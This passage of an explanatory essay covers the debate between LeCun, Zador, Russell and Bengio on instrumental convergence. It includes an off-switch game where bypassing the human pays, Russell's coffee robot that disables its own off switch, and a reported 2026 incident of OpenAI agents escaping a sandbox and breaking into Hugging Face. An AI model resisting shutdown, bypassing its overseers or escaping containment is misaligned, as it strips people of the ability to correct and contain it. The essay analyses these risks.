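If the machine always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected value is 1. If the machine instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. So even a machine with exactly the right goal, working for a perfectly rational person, should sometimes act without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

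Bypassing her is good for her in this example, but she can't easily distinguish a machine that bypasses her for her benefit from one with the wrong goal. If the machine could share all its information with her, it could safely leave every decision to her, but people may not be able to understand all the information a superintelligence has. The game is also very different from current practice, because developers don't generally build LLMs to calculate their uncertainty about what people want and defer accordingly.

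### Tools, horns and elephants

Brooks argued in 2014 that AI is a tool and not a threat, because nobody is close to building a machine with a will of its own. This is a fair answer to films about murderous robots, but it doesn't answer Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee and disables its own off switch. That robot has no malice and little will beyond the goal of fetching coffee.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Intelligence helped our violent primate ancestors win status and have offspring. But intelligence doesn't itself create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups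 without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. In their view, machines have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so they can serve whatever goals we give them.

Much of this agrees with Bostrom. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence supplies the means to a goal and not the goal itself, which is nearly the orthogonality thesis. They leave out instrumental convergence, which explains how a machine could seek power without any instinct for it. They cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, as an example of a goal that would protect people. The example is unfortunate, since many of Asimov's stories are about how such laws go wrong.

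They expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and they worry about lost jobs, inequality and failures in systems that lives depend on. But they write that even in the worst case, the robots will stay under our command.

LeCun has since compared future machines to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than their boss but mostly don't want his job. He thinks engineers can design machines to be like that, with guardrails among their goals. The comparison shows that a cleverer party can serve a less clever one, but not how to build a machine that would. Laws, salaries and reputations also keep staff loyal.

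### The argument on Facebook

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook in 2019, the two sides answered each other directly. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

A commenter, Elliot Olds, opened with instrumental convergence, arguing that a machine told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down because it can't make money while it is off. Russell added a version of the coffee robot that can press a button to disable the human. If the robot's only goal is coffee and there is any chance that the human will switch it off, its best plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

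Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun made five points:

1. The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Engineers would have a way to add new safeguards when something unexpected went wrong.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person.
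5. A machine built only to stop a rogue one would always win with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first point holds for tasks that end, but making money is a task with no end. The fifth is doubtful because AlphaZero's general method beat the best specialist chess programs, and because somebody would have to give the guard machine the right objective too. LeCun's case therefore depends mostly on the safeguards in his second and third points.

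Zador argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because people would retaliate. He added that a robot strong enough to withstand retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. Russell was clearly right here, though Zador was also right that killing people is only one of many possible plans.

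LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would build one. Russell replied that people do it all the time, and gave the example of software that picks social-media posts to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw the change as an ordinary correction, like the improvements engineers made after early jetliners lost wings.

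Russell's other example was the fossil-fuel industry. He argued that nobody designed oil companies to threaten humanity, but they pursued profit as a fixed objective and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them. LeCun thought that designing good objectives for companies was a problem for law and economics, and that machines would be easier to control because engineers can change their objectives directly. He also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was reasonable then, but companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

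Bengio suggested that the two sides might differ partly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. Bengio also worried that somebody greedy for power might release a dangerous machine even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

By the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people can't change. Bengio answered that as systems grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

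It remains unsettled whether people could correct a bad objective in time. Facebook could replace its objective because the damage built up slowly and the software could not resist. Under instrumental convergence, a more capable machine would have a reason to resist, and a fast takeoff would leave people fewer chances to notice the problem first. LeCun's confidence therefore depends partly on his belief that progress will be gradual.

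In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, thinks all four men missed the real question, which is how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best strategy, or that a machine learns to seek power in training. He thinks Russell's robot shows only that the probability is above zero, and LeCun's safeguards only that it is below one.

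### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and, without human direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published in *Fortune* on 1 October, LeCun said he has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He blamed engineers, saying the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and their *sandboxes*, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI laboratories don't understand the basics of cybersecurity.

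LeCun was harsher about the people who disagree with him. He called Amodei "deluded" and accused him of being under the influence of effective altruism, a movement that began by comparing how much good charities do per dollar and now focuses heavily on the dangers of AI. Amodei denies being a member. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* reports that LeCun also called Amodei honest, and that LeCun now runs a competing company.

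Others draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher also criticised the laboratories' grasp of cybersecurity, but named this weakness as one of the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world". LeCun's own description fits Russell's argument well, because if the agents were only doing what people had asked, those requests didn't rule out breaking into another company.

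The incident also weakens LeCun's 2019 argument that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. He now thinks that some of the leading laboratories built theirs horribly. He could reply that these were early mistakes, that nobody died, and that better sandboxes will fix them, as better wings fixed the jetliners. That may well be true of present agents, but it is less certain for machines that can find flaws in a sandbox better than their makers can fix them.

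None of this shows that the agents wanted power, and an insecure sandbox is an engineering fault whatever they wanted. But Russell expects a catastrophe to begin with an engineering fault, so calling the incidents bad engineering doesn't settle whether worse ones will follow.

*Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun is more afraid of *regulatory capture*, in which the biggest companies use public alarm to get rules that keep smaller rivals out. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in. Perfil's columnist writes that Bessent concluded the companies must answer for such failures, while LeCun concluded there was nothing to fear. A law requiring secure sandboxes would address the fault LeCun describes, though a company the size of OpenAI could probably afford to comply more easily than a start-up.
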